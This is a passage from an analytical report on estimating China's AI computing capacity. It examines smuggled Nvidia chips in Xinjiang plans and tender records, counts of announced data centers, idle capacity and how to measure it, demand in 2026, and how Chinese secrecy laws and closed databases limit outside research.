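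The figure of 25,000 now looks low. It is close to the bottom of the range ChinaTalk uses for chips smuggled in 2024 alone, and the later Supermicro case involved enough money to buy tens of thousands of chips. The doubt about sending so many to one place has held up better, since no published record shows a delivery near that scale.

Nvidia raised a different objection. It told Bloomberg that looking for restricted chips online is very different from building a working data center, which needs engineering support that the company doesn't provide for restricted products. It also thought smuggled chips made little economic sense when Huawei's were available locally. Nvidia has an obvious interest in playing down diversion, but its point about support is reasonable. Tom's Hardware notes that companies usually connect thousands of chips with help from Nvidia's specialists, but expects that Chinese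 companies might try without them and accept lower performance.

### What followed in Yiwu

Yiwu did become a working computing site. Yu (2026), a reporter for Xinjiang Daily, describes a computing zone of 1,400 mu (about 93 hectares) there, which is probably the compound in Bloomberg's documents. At the end of January 2026, the zone had 17 computing companies and 7,500 petaflops in use, and workers were connecting another 14,500. The main building, the Tianshan Smart Valley Advanced Computing Cluster, has a planned capacity of more than 60,000 petaflops.

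If these figures use the 16-bit format, the comparison with Bloomberg's plan is:

80,500 chips × 0.99 petaflops ≈ 79,700 petaflops planned

7,500 ÷ 79,700 ≈ 9% in use

22,000 ÷ 79,700 ≈ 28% in use or being connected

If they are 8-bit, both percentages halve.

Later reports also describe a real but modest operation. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) describes hundreds of servers running in a 200-square-meter room at Tianshan Smart Valley in May. A local official told Xinhua that companies had been visiting almost every day since March. Yan (2026), in *What is a petaflop worth?*, reports that on September 9 a computing base in Hami began supplying the carmaker Changan, which is training a driver-assistance model. Changan's engineers work in Chongqing, where electricity costs 0.7 to 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.35 yuan in Yiwu.

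None of these reports identifies the chips. The 7,500 petaflops could come from about 7,600 H100s or from a larger number of Huawei chips. The documents led Bloomberg to a real site, which the local government later partly filled, but the claim that made the story important in Washington is still unconfirmed.

A satellite image could at least test the size, because cooling equipment for 100 MW of servers would be hard to miss. But Cottier and Bye searched for large sites mainly in the major hubs, and Xinjiang isn't one of the eight regions in the Eastern Data, Western Computing program, so they may not have looked there.

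Official figures for Xinjiang need the same care as the plans. Tom's Hardware cites Chinese government statements from before July 2025 that a data center in Xinjiang already provided 24,000 petaflops to cities such as Chongqing. If that data center was in Yiwu, the statements must have included capacity that was not yet running, because six months later the whole zone had only 7,500 petaflops in use. Workers were still connecting another 14,500, and the total of 22,000 is close enough to the official figure that the statements may have counted both.

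Tuoli, another county in Xinjiang, allows a cleaner comparison of filed and operating capacity because a local official gave Yu both figures. In early 2026, plans filed by 22 companies totaled 75,000 petaflops, and 12,500 petaflops were running. An observer who treated the filings as operating capacity would have overestimated it by a factor of six. The official expected 30,000 petaflops to be running by the end of the year, or 40% of the filed amount.

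### Why a plan might list chips that nobody has

Developers in Xinjiang stood to gain from ambitious plans. Local officials offered a 20% discount on electricity, financial incentives, and housing support for AI experts, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials also have reasons to welcome such plans. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the US research nonprofit C4ADS, finds that local officials often justify projects by citing central government programs, even in regions like Xinjiang and Tibet that the programs don't name.

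The H100 was also the best-known AI chip, so a developer describing a large AI data center in 2024 could have given its size as a number of H100s and chosen a supplier later. This is speculation, as nobody has published evidence of a developer listing Nvidia chips just to win approval. One reason to doubt it is that the H20 was still legal when local governments approved the 39 projects, so a developer who only wanted to look plausible could have listed that chip instead. Tom's Hardware takes the choice of the H100 and H200 as a sign that the companies wanted those chips' speed and memory, and calculates that replacing 115,000 H100s would take 380,000 to 770,000 H20s.

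Kondi suggests several reasons why Chinese buyers still request Western hardware in general in project documents. New systems may have to work with older Western ones, Western products remain the global standard, and buyers may expect to get the hardware through smuggling or after a change in US policy. If the Yiwu buyers expected a policy change, they were partly right, since the US began licensing some H200 sales in January 2026.

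Kondi's search of Xinjiang records gave a very different result from Bloomberg's. C4ADS went through about 420,000 projects approved by the regional authorities and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organization that runs much of the local economy, and picked out those that mentioned data centers. All the chips in those documents were below the threshold for export controls. For example, a vocational school in Yanqi county ordered ten desktop computers with Nvidia gaming cards for a facial-recognition system.

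Part of the difference may come from the search term. C4ADS searched for the Chinese phrase for "data center" (数据中心), but many AI projects have names that use the terms for "computing power" (算力) or "intelligent computing" (智算) instead. A document about a large AI site might never contain the phrase C4ADS searched for. Bloomberg used tenders and company filings as well as approvals, and it also covered Qinghai.

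### Restricted chips in tender records

Small purchases are better evidence about chips than big plans are, because a public buyer has to specify what it wants and then report what it paid. In 2024, Reuters used purchase records to identify ten Chinese buyers of Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. TechNode's *Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte suspected of illegally exporting advanced Nvidia chips* (2024) lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a state-run aviation research center among them. All ten acquired the servers after the US tightened its rules in November 2023. But trading these chips inside China isn't illegal, and the sellers may have used stock bought before the rules changed.

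That innocent explanation becomes less plausible with time, and it hardly applies to the H200, which Nvidia only started shipping in 2024. Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found several Chinese universities and research institutes buying or renting restricted chips through domestic suppliers. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research and has been on the US trade blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) from a little-known company called Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology.

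| Buyer | What it bought or rented in 2026 | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | Two H200s | 874,700 yuan |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | Seven months' use of a server with eight H200s | 441,700 yuan |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | Computing services requiring at least 24 A100s | 375,000 yuan |
| Shenzhen University | Three H100s | 769,800 yuan |
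| Wuhan University of Technology | A server with one H100 | 355,000 yuan |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Four A100s | 344,000 yuan |

Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $61,500 per H200, two to three times the $22,000 to $30,000 that Epoch AI gives as Nvidia's price for that generation. Some of the difference could cover installation or other equipment, but sellers would probably charge a large markup for a chip that the university can't buy legally.

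The rental contract doesn't fit this pattern. The rent works out at about 7,900 yuan per chip per month, so an owner who had paid the university's purchase price would need more than four and a half years to earn it back, even before electricity costs. The owner probably paid much less for its chips. It may also keep them in another country, where H200s are easier to buy. Baptista found little in the records about where the rented servers operate or where any of the chips came from, so a rental by a Chinese university doesn't prove that the chips are in China.

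An H200 in a Chinese university may have been smuggled, but since January 2026 it could also have come from a company that imported it legally under a US license and then passed it on. The licensing policy doesn't cover blacklisted universities, so a sale to Northwestern Polytechnical would break the intent of the rules either way, but only a smuggled chip would add to an estimate of smuggling.

Other work has found the same pattern at more institutions. In an earlier article, Baptista described notices from two blacklisted universities, Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, for Super Micro systems with four and eight A100s. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported in November on another sanctioned institution. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth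 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. One buyer, the state institute CAICT, ordered four A100s from a company that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

C4ADS also explains that keyword searches for a chip can miss purchases because buyers often include the chips in large orders with many products and several vendors. Its examples include a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, which it correctly marks as not yet awarded. Anyone counting purchases from such records has to keep unawarded tenders separate.

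Even a perfect search of tender records would find few chips, because private companies can buy servers without a public tender. ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 312,000 H100 equivalents. At that rate, the 56 chips would be around 0.03% of the number smuggled over a period of the same length. Tender records are valuable for enforcement because they can prove that a named buyer obtained a restricted chip despite the controls, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many such chips China has.

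### Adding up announced projects

Strider, a US company that sells intelligence from public sources, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit in Washington, tried to get a national total from announcements. Their report, *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), identified 207 AI data centers owned by Chinese organizations, with a combined capacity of more than 750 exaflops.

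A site had to meet four conditions to make the list. Chinese sources had to describe it as an "intelligent computing center" or a "supercomputing center", and authoritative Chinese sources also had to describe it as a place for deep learning, machine learning or services based on advanced algorithms. It had to have a Chinese owner, and it had to have been publicly announced before March 2025. Two of the 207 sites are in Indonesia and the Philippines.

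Strider sorted the sites into 106 that were complete or operating and 101 that were only announced. It counted a whole site as operational if any part was running, and it used the maximum planned capacity for projects with several phases. A campus with one finished building out of ten would therefore appear as operational at its full planned capacity.

| Status | Sites | Sites with a capacity figure | Capacity |
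|---|---|---|---|
| Complete or operating | 106 | 94 | More than 350 exaflops |
| Announced | 101 | 74 | More than 395 exaflops |

More than half of the total was therefore in sites that had not opened. Strider and SCSP acknowledge that their figure reflects long-term potential, and that many sites would need five to ten years to reach full capacity. Their conclusion that China would exceed its 2025 target of 105 exaflops for AI is less careful. That target was for capacity by the end of the year, measured in 32-bit format. Strider could rarely establish the format for individual sites, used 16-bit figures where it could, and added all the figures together.

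The ministry's figure of 748 exaflops for the end of March 2025 counts installed capacity, so it should be compared with Strider's 350 exaflops for operating sites, not with Strider's total, which is almost identical by coincidence. The 350 exaflops is less than half the ministry's figure even though it includes unfinished phases, so Strider missed a great deal of capacity unless the two used very different number formats. Strider's count of 207 data centers was probably also too low, because a state-affiliated research institute had already counted more than 250 AI data centers built or under construction by mid-2024.

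The report also gives inconsistent counts of the sites with capacity data: 184 in one place, 170 in another, and a total of 168 across the two rows of the table. This would matter less if outsiders could check the list, but Strider relies partly on its proprietary data and provides its sources only on request.

Counts also depend heavily on what an analyst treats as one project, as Bloomberg's and Strider's figures show. Strider found no Chinese region with more than 16 AI data centers, so Xinjiang and Qinghai together had at most 32. Bloomberg found 39 approvals in those two regions in a single quarter. Strider may have missed some data centers, but several companies in one compound can also file separate plans, which an analyst could reasonably count as one data center or as a dozen.

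Double counting is more likely when records come from different places. Records of the computing zone in Yiwu, the Tianshan Smart Valley building inside it and the "Chongqing Computing Power Base" in Hami may cover some of the same machines. Chongqing also counts the capacity to which it can assign work, wherever the servers are. The Chongqing Municipal Government's September 2025 draft, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, set a target of 110,000 petaflops for 2027, and the final plan of June 2026 lowered it to 100,000. Both versions rely partly on computing in Xinjiang, so adding Chongqing's total to Xinjiang's would count the shared servers twice.

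### DeepSeek's job advertisements

Job advertisements can reveal a project before any official document does. In April 2026, CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* reported that DeepSeek had advertised several senior positions in Ulanqab for people to manage a data center from the start of the project through construction and delivery to operation.

More than three months later, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned a 1 GW data center in the city. *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026) relays that the company wanted part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. The advertisements had revealed the city and the kind of project, but not its size, its chips or whether DeepSeek would own the building.

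A job advertisement is in one way better evidence than an investment approval. A company that wants subsidies has a reason to exaggerate its plans to officials, but it gains little by advertising for construction managers in a city where it doesn't intend to build. The company may still change its plans, and China Daily reported later in the summer that DeepSeek had not committed itself.

The reported size is also hard to match with the reported chips. Even if each of the 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Bloomberg's later report needed twice as much power as a 910C, together they would use less than half of 1 GW. The chips could be for a first phase, or the two reports could describe different versions of the plan.

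It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's gigawatt would add to the capacity others have announced. If DeepSeek became a tenant at Envision's 2 GW campus in Ulanqab, an analyst who added the two announcements would get 3 GW for a single 2 GW site. Z.ai's 1 GW data center could also be counted twice, because the company has not disclosed its location and analysts may already have listed it under its landlord's name.

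## Reports of idle data centers

A finished data center adds little to China's computing power if nobody uses it. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review (2025) reported that many of the country's new AI data centers stood idle. Contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company told the magazine that most of the companies running these centers were struggling to survive. At the height of demand, an H100 chip could sell for up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on the black market. By early 2025, Xiao Li, a project manager who had moved from real-estate contracting into AI in 2023, saw many sellers and few buyers.

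The article took its main figures from other organizations. KZ Consulting, a market research firm, counted more than 500 new data-center projects announced in 2023 and 2024. A state-affiliated industry association said at least 150 new data centers were finished and running by the end of 2024. Both figures are plausible, since the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported nearly 150 AI computing projects in operation by late 2024 and almost 400 more under construction or planned, according to Irene and Nick in ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” Is Fake* (2026). However, the newspaper may have used the same source.

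The figure other outlets repeated most was that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. MIT Technology Review attributed it to two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, but did not explain what they had counted. "Computing resources" could mean racks, chips or hours of chip time. The figure is also a maximum and covers only new capacity, so it doesn't mean that 80% of all AI chips in China were idle.

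Four months later, Reuters (2025) cited four anonymous sources who put utilization at around 20 to 30%, which would leave 70 to 80% unused. The sources may have been repeating the earlier Chinese reports rather than independently confirming them. Reuters did not define utilization either.

The Star's *Tech war* (2024) had reported an even lower figure from a state research body, which found that companies' own servers used less than 5% of their CPU capacity. CPUs are the ordinary processors in a server, so this figure shows almost nothing about AI chips.

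### Four kinds of idleness

A data center can be idle in at least four ways, and reports rarely specify which one they mean.

| Kind of idleness | What the owner has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Empty building | A finished building with a power connection | Racks and chips |
| Racks without power | Racks, perhaps with servers in them | Electricity to the servers |
| Chips without customers | Servers that are switched on | Anyone to rent them |
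| Poorly used chips | Paying customers | Steady, efficient work |

Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, drew similar distinctions at a conference in November 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, he wanted the industry to report separately how many chips are in racks, how many it has allocated to customers, and how many do useful work. He considered the last figure the most important.

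Even well-run chips fall far short of their peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) finds that 40 to 50% of peak speed is fairly good for a cluster training a model. A data center could therefore rent out every chip, keep them all busy, and still run below 50% of its peak speed.

A hypothetical site has space and power for 10,000 AI chips. Customers run jobs on their rented chips 80% of the time, and the chips reach half their peak speed while working.

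| Stage | Chips | Share of the site's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Space and power available | 10,000 | 100% |
| Installed | 8,000 | 80% |
| Switched on | 7,000 | 70% |
| Rented | 5,000 | 50% |
| Working at an average moment | 4,000 | 40% |
| Equivalent number working at peak speed | 2,000 | 20% |

The landlord can truthfully say that 70% of the site is in service. An engineer who measures the work done as a share of the site's maximum capacity gets 20%, and a newspaper could then report that 80% of the site is unused.

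Science and Technology Daily described a real center with a similar problem, more than 20 kilometers outside a western city. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Servers filled less than half of its racks, and those servers had a utilization rate below 30%. If both figures are right, the center used less than 15% of its planned capacity.

The occupancy figures for Ulanqab (64% of racks in operation) and Horinger (76%) cover only the first two kinds of idleness, so use of the chips could be much lower. Reuters' figure of 20 to 30% is harder to interpret because it could be the share of chips that are rented, which would be disastrous for the owners, or the share of peak speed that the chips reach, which would be roughly half to two-thirds of what CAICT considers good.

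Averages across centers can also mislead when the centers differ in size. Suppose a hundred small centers have 200 chips each and use 20% of them, while one large center has 20,000 chips and uses 80%. Average utilization across the centers is then about 21%, but half of all the chips are in use. Reports about struggling local centers could therefore be accurate even if most of China's AI chips were busy.

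### Why owners built too much

A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments tended to build without considering real demand, because they assumed that government bodies and state-owned companies would buy the computing power. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion yuan in 2024.

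Local officials encouraged data-center construction with subsidies, cheaper rent and tax breaks, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian think tank. Shaanxi province was not a hub in the Eastern Data, Western Computing program, but it built 22 large data centers in the hope of becoming one. Some developers could profit even from an empty data center. MIT Technology Review reported that they mainly wanted the benefits that came with one, such as subsidized electricity they could resell or land that helped them get loans.

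Developers who did want to rent out chips faced a collapse in rents. MIT Technology Review reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a high of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Eight H100s cost 1.6 million yuan at the peak black-market price. Ignoring all other costs, the old rent would cover that price in nine months. The new rent would take 21 months, or about seven years if the server were rented out only a quarter of the time.

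Remote locations were another common explanation. The government had wanted network delays of at most 20 milliseconds by 2025, but the project manager cited by Reuters said many western facilities still missed this target. Long delays are a problem for running models that have to answer users immediately, but they matter much less for training, which can take weeks.

Distance probably explains less than this suggests. CAICT puts the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for text chat and 200 for generating images, so a center that misses the 20-millisecond target could still do much of this work. Ulanqab and Horinger are close enough to Beijing that distance matters little, but Xinjiang is much farther from most customers.

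Irene and Nick's better argument against remote sites is that cheap electricity saves little. They cite an estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW AI data center over three years, since chips and construction cost far more. A 20% discount on electricity, like the one Xinjiang offered, would then cut the total by only 1%. Difficulty finding staff could easily cancel out that saving at a remote center. In 2021, 87.5% of China's data-center specialists were in the north, east and south of the country.

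Some owners also didn't know how to run an AI data center. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* reported in September 2024 that Chinese media had found companies that lacked the skills for complex AI work. An AI server needs much more support than an ordinary one, because customers may have to adapt their software to the chips and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks.

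Mixed hardware made this harder, because many centers combined Nvidia chips with Huawei's and other Chinese ones, which run different software and are difficult to use together. Size was also a problem. CAICT says that training a large model from scratch takes a cluster of at least 10,000 advanced chips, while a center with a few hundred petaflops can only adapt existing models or run them. In 16-bit format, that is only a few hundred H100 equivalents. Dozens of such centers could therefore be idle while an AI company still had nowhere to train its next model.

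In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could use. According to MIT Technology Review, it led many Chinese companies to stop training their own large models and build on existing ones. This hurt owners who had planned their data centers for training. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based magazine, argued that they could still adapt the buildings to other work, much as telecom companies later found uses for optical fiber they had laid too early.

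The glut predates DeepSeek's R1, so R1 cannot have caused it. The Chinese outlet AI Technology Review described idle servers and closed centers in late 2023, according to Data Center Knowledge, and The Star reported a glut in October 2024. R1 may even have helped some centers. A county-level center in Lichuan, in the mountains of Hubei province, began offering DeepSeek's models in February 2025, and CAICT reports that it was more than 80% full within three months of opening. CAICT chose the center as a model case, so it is unlikely to be typical.

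### The government's response

Beijing acknowledged the problem and tried to limit new construction. In early 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, began a nationwide assessment of data centers. Reuters reported that the commission had tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. The commission also wanted new projects to show that they had buyers and would reach a minimum utilization rate.

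The Strategist gives the minimum utilization as 60% and says cities whose existing data centers operate below 50% may not build new large ones. The 60% must refer to something like occupied racks or rented chips, because even a good training cluster would fall short if officials measured its computing speed as a share of its peak. Xi Jinping also criticized local leaders, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

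Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Yet state investment continued at nearly the previous year's pace, reaching 12.4 billion yuan for 2025 by July, and most of it went to Xinjiang.

The government planned to pool surplus capacity in existing data centers and sell it. In May 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan to connect computing centers across the country, according to *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (Gong, 2025), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN. The ministry wanted common standards by 2026 and was working with the three state telecom operators on a platform to sell the computing power. Chen Yili of CAICT said users would only need to specify how much computing and network capacity they wanted, without worrying about the chips. His slides gave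 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power nationwide.

Pooling computing power is much harder than pooling electricity. A program written for Nvidia chips may need weeks of work before it runs well on Huawei's, and a customer who needs 10,000 connected chips can't use 50 centers with 200 each. CAICT reports a test in which China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometers apart at more than 95% of the speed of a single cluster, but such tests need very fast connections between the sites, which an idle county data center is unlikely to have.

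By early 2026, the national monitoring platform could assign work to only about 7% of the country's AI computing capacity. In Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, the local platform had connected 20 centers with 3,555 petaflops and had served 17 companies for a total of 24 million yuan, according to CAICT. If the capacity is measured in 16-bit format, it equals about 450 servers with eight H100s each. At 75,000 yuan a month per server, 24 million yuan would rent them all for only about three weeks. The platform therefore brought the centers little business, but they may have had customers outside it, so this doesn't prove that they were idle.

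Governments also subsidize demand. In June 2026, Lian reported that Hohhot was setting aside 50 million yuan a year for "compute vouchers", which companies can spend on computing power. At that month's rental prices, this would rent about 500 H100s for a year, or 0.4% of the city's reported capacity. Since November 2025, the state has also offered electricity discounts of up to 50% to data centers that use Chinese chips. The Strategist cites the discounts as evidence of weak demand. They could equally be meant to offset the cost of the extra power that Chinese chips need, a purpose The Strategist also mentions.

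### Demand in 2026

By the second half of 2026, Chinese companies were complaining about a shortage. Economic Daily's *一场席卷产业链的供需博弈* (2026) reported in September that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had raised their prices for computing services that year, some by more than 30%. Cloud companies with large numbers of idle chips would normally cut prices.

Rents have also risen. The investor website CFi.CN, in *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), reports that the monthly rent for an H100 server around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November. The June figure is close to the 63,000 yuan a month that Northwestern Polytechnical University paid for a server with eight H200s. Older chips usually get cheaper, but the rent for the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, rose 48% in five months. The November rent was still only about half the earlier peak.

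Claims about the size of the shortage are less reliable than the prices. A manager at Tencent's cloud business said demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global. CFi.CN cites brokerage research with a similar ratio, 417% growth in demand and 128% in supply, so the two claims may have the same origin. Cloud companies and brokers both benefit when customers and investors expect a shortage.

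Even if these growth rates are right, they don't prove that there is one. If customers used 25% of the available capacity at the start, demand would grow to 5.17 times its original level and supply to 2.28 times:

25% × 5.17 ÷ 2.28 ≈ 57%

More than 40% of the capacity would still be unused. The rising prices are therefore better evidence of a shortage than the growth rates.

Companies are also spending heavily. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested a combined $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The article, which introduces SemiAnalysis's commercial database of more than 1,000 Chinese data-center facilities, also reports that the landlords GDS and VNET signed orders for 1.3 GW of space in the first half of the year. Customers can order space before they use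 it, but electricity consumption by internet data services also rose by 44% in the same period, so much of the new capacity was evidently drawing power.

### Surplus and shortage together

Some of the glut persisted in 2026. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced computing alongside underused older and weaker chips. Liang attributes the unused capacity to incompatible software, poor coordination between buyers and sellers, and inadequate systems for assigning work. Everlyn and colleagues also find high vacancy rates alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute the vacancies partly to the industry's history of building for many small customers, whereas AI companies want large blocks of space.

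Zheng adds that the shortage depends on the time of day. Centers can be full at peak hours and idle at night, and they don't charge less at night to attract more work. A center with an average utilization rate of 50% could therefore still turn customers away at peak hours every day.

Surplus and shortage probably existed together from the beginning. In 2023, buyers were paying black-market prices for H100s while AI Technology Review reported idle servers elsewhere. This account fits early 2025 less well, because rents for H100 servers had also fallen sharply by then. Some owners of good chips evidently also had trouble finding customers, or had bought when prices were unsustainably high.

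Growing demand has since absorbed much of the surplus in good chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that black-market prices for racks of Nvidia's B300, a chip one generation newer than the H100, have reached $2.8 million. The remaining idle capacity seems to be mostly in weaker chips, small centers and places that few customers want to use. Nobody has published a count of it.

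### What outsiders can detect

| Kind of idleness | Possible evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Empty building | Missing cooling equipment, or fans that never seem to move | The cooling may be off in winter, or the fans may be out of sight |
| Racks without power | The same still fans, plus a contract award for servers | The supplier may not have delivered the servers |
| Chips without customers | Low electricity use, many offers to rent | The owner may be using the chips itself |
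| Poorly used chips | Almost none | A busy chip may be doing useful or wasteful work |

Satellite images are most useful for the first two kinds. Snow on a cooling unit or fans that aren't moving can suggest that a building is inactive, especially if the same signs appear in several images over a year. The images can't show whether the building contains racks. This matters for forecasts because an owner with installed servers could start using them quickly, while the owner of an empty building still has to get chips.

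Electricity data could reveal much of the third kind if outsiders had it for individual sites. In the invented data center, suppose a working chip and its share of the server draw 1.5 kW, and a chip that is switched on but waiting draws a fifth of that:

4,000 × 1.5 kW + 3,000 × 0.3 kW = 6.9 MW

The full site would draw 15 MW, so an observer who worked out from its electricity bill that it drew 6.9 MW would calculate a utilization rate of 46%. A site with only 4,600 chips, all busy, would also draw 6.9 MW, so the observer would need to know how many chips were installed to tell the two apart. Neither bill would show how close the working chips came to their peak speed.

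National figures are even less informative, because the same data could mean that 45% of China's data-center capacity was unused or that none was. Everlyn and colleagues put the capacity at more than 24 GW, and internet data services drew an average of 13.3 GW in July 2026, about 55% of that. But the state telecom operators own a third of the capacity, and grid companies may count the operators' electricity use under telecommunications instead. Excluding that third leaves 16 GW, and full data centers of that size would typically draw 9.6 to 12.8 GW on average, less than the reported 13.3 GW.

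Rental prices are probably the best public evidence of whether chips have customers, though they cover a whole market rather than one site. They are also of little help in judging companies such as Alibaba that use many of their own chips. An outsider would need the operator's records of what the chips were doing to assess the fourth kind of idleness.

The accuracy of a chip estimate also depends on whether an idle data center has empty racks or unused chips. If Alibaba's buildings in Zhangbei have empty racks, Epoch AI's estimate of the chips there is too high. If the racks are full but the chips have no customers, the estimate can be correct, and Alibaba could start using the chips whenever it needed them.

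## Secrecy, closed databases and gaps in coverage

Alibaba presumably knows how full its racks in Zhangbei are, but outsiders have to guess. Some such gaps exist because companies keep information private, and others because Chinese officials withhold records or block foreign access to them. Not all of these gaps make estimates too low.

| What outsiders lack | Usual effect on an estimate |
|---|---|
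| Any report or document about a site | Totals built up from sites are too low |
| Records of secret or private purchases | Chip counts from tenders are too low |
| Company ownership records | Analysts count one project twice or name the wrong owner |
| News that a project was delayed or cancelled | Totals of announced capacity are too high |
| The chip model or number format | The estimate can be wrong in either direction, often by a factor of two |

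Counts based on chip sales avoid most of these problems, apart from smuggling.

### What the secrecy laws cover

Two Chinese laws create most of the legal risk for people who collect or pass on information about infrastructure. Neither mentions data centers, so much of the risk depends on how officials interpret the laws' general terms.

The National People's Congress' revised *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) took effect in July 2023. Article 4 defines espionage to include stealing, "spying out", or illegally buying or providing state secrets, intelligence or any other data "related to national security or interests". A foreign research institute can commit this offense without any link to a spy agency, as can a person in China who colludes with the institute or takes its money for the work.

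The law doesn't define which data relate to national security or interests. The acts it prohibits limit its scope somewhat, since downloading a public tender is hard to describe as stealing or spying. But a contractor paid by a foreign analyst to photograph a substation, or an engineer who tells the analyst which chips a building holds, can't be sure whether they are breaking the law.

The risk falls mostly on people in China, such as local sources, because an analyst who studies satellite images in California can avoid it by staying out of the country. The National People's Congress lets state security officers detain a person for up to 15 days for espionage too minor to be a crime, and impose a fine, normally of up to 50,000 yuan ($7,000). Anyone who knowingly helps faces the same penalties. Officers can also inspect phones and computers, and people they question about espionage may not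 refuse to answer. A foreigner can face an exit ban while under suspicion, or deportation and a ten-year ban on returning.

The second law, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), allows officials to classify matters of economic development, science and technology if disclosure could harm national security or interests. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) points out that the 2024 revision kept the old definition of a state secret, so officials already had this power. According to the Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), officials publish the detailed lists of secret matters only "within the relevant scope", so an outsider may have no way to check whether a data center's power use is on one.

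The revision affects this work mainly by influencing what people publish. Article 35 requires government bodies to review information for secrets before they release it, and an official who is unsure about a figure can leave it out. Article 58 provides for punishing officials who classify too much or too little, but only if the consequences are serious, which is more likely with a leak than with an unpublished table. Article 42 requires buyers of secret goods to follow secrecy rules, so the military's chip purchases may never appear in public tenders.

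Article 36 is the most relevant to estimating computing capacity. It covers data that become secret only when combined, and requires the bodies holding the data to protect them. Outsiders work out what a data center contains by combining a satellite image, a contract award and an electricity figure that may each be harmless. The article doesn't forbid foreigners to do this, but it gives an agency a reason to withhold a record that reveals nothing by itself.

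Some lawyers and commentators think foreign alarm about the 2024 revision goes too far. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* finds that it mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. The revision also refers to "work secrets", a lower category of sensitive government information. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* notes that this category already appeared in a 2005 law on civil servants and applies mainly to government bodies. Article 4 of the revised law still requires officials to disclose whatever other laws make public. These points are more reassuring for foreign companies than for researchers, who get much of their evidence from local governments and state-owned firms.

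There is little evidence of how the authorities apply these laws to research on infrastructure. *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (Zhu and Xie, 2023) reports that in spring 2023 police detained five local employees of Mintz, a US firm that investigates companies for investors, and questioned staff at the US consultancy Bain in Shanghai. The foreign ministry said Mintz was suspected of unlawful business operations. Both actions came before the revised Counterespionage Law took effect, and neither has a reported connection to data centers. Bloomberg's reporter later visited the construction site in Yiwu and published what he found.

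The laws may do more to discourage people from talking than to punish them, but this effect is hard to measure. None of the eight data-center operators in Yiwu gave Bloomberg an interview. They may have been worried about the law or reluctant to discuss banned chips with a journalist. Satellite images can't show which chips were inside, as a willing source could have.

### Closed databases

In July 2022, China's internet regulator issued rules requiring security reviews before companies could send certain data abroad. After the rules took effect that September, several commercial and academic databases began to restrict foreign users.

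| Database | What foreign users lost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, a financial data service | Companies' shareholders and ultimate owners, and home and land sales in some cities | From September 2022 |
| Qichacha and Tianyancha, company registries | The whole service | By May 2023 |
| CNKI, the main academic database | Theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data | April 2023 |

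The first two rows come from Zhu and Xie, and the list of what CNKI closed comes from Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’*. A Wall Street Journal article excerpted in beSpacific's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box* also lists patents and procurement documents among the records that foreigners could no longer fully use.

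For data-center research, the ownership records are probably the most serious loss. A project's approval often names only a local company set up for the project, and the registry shows who controls that company. Without the registry, an analyst may mistake two subsidiaries of one developer for competitors, or list the same project twice, once under the local company's name and once under its parent's.

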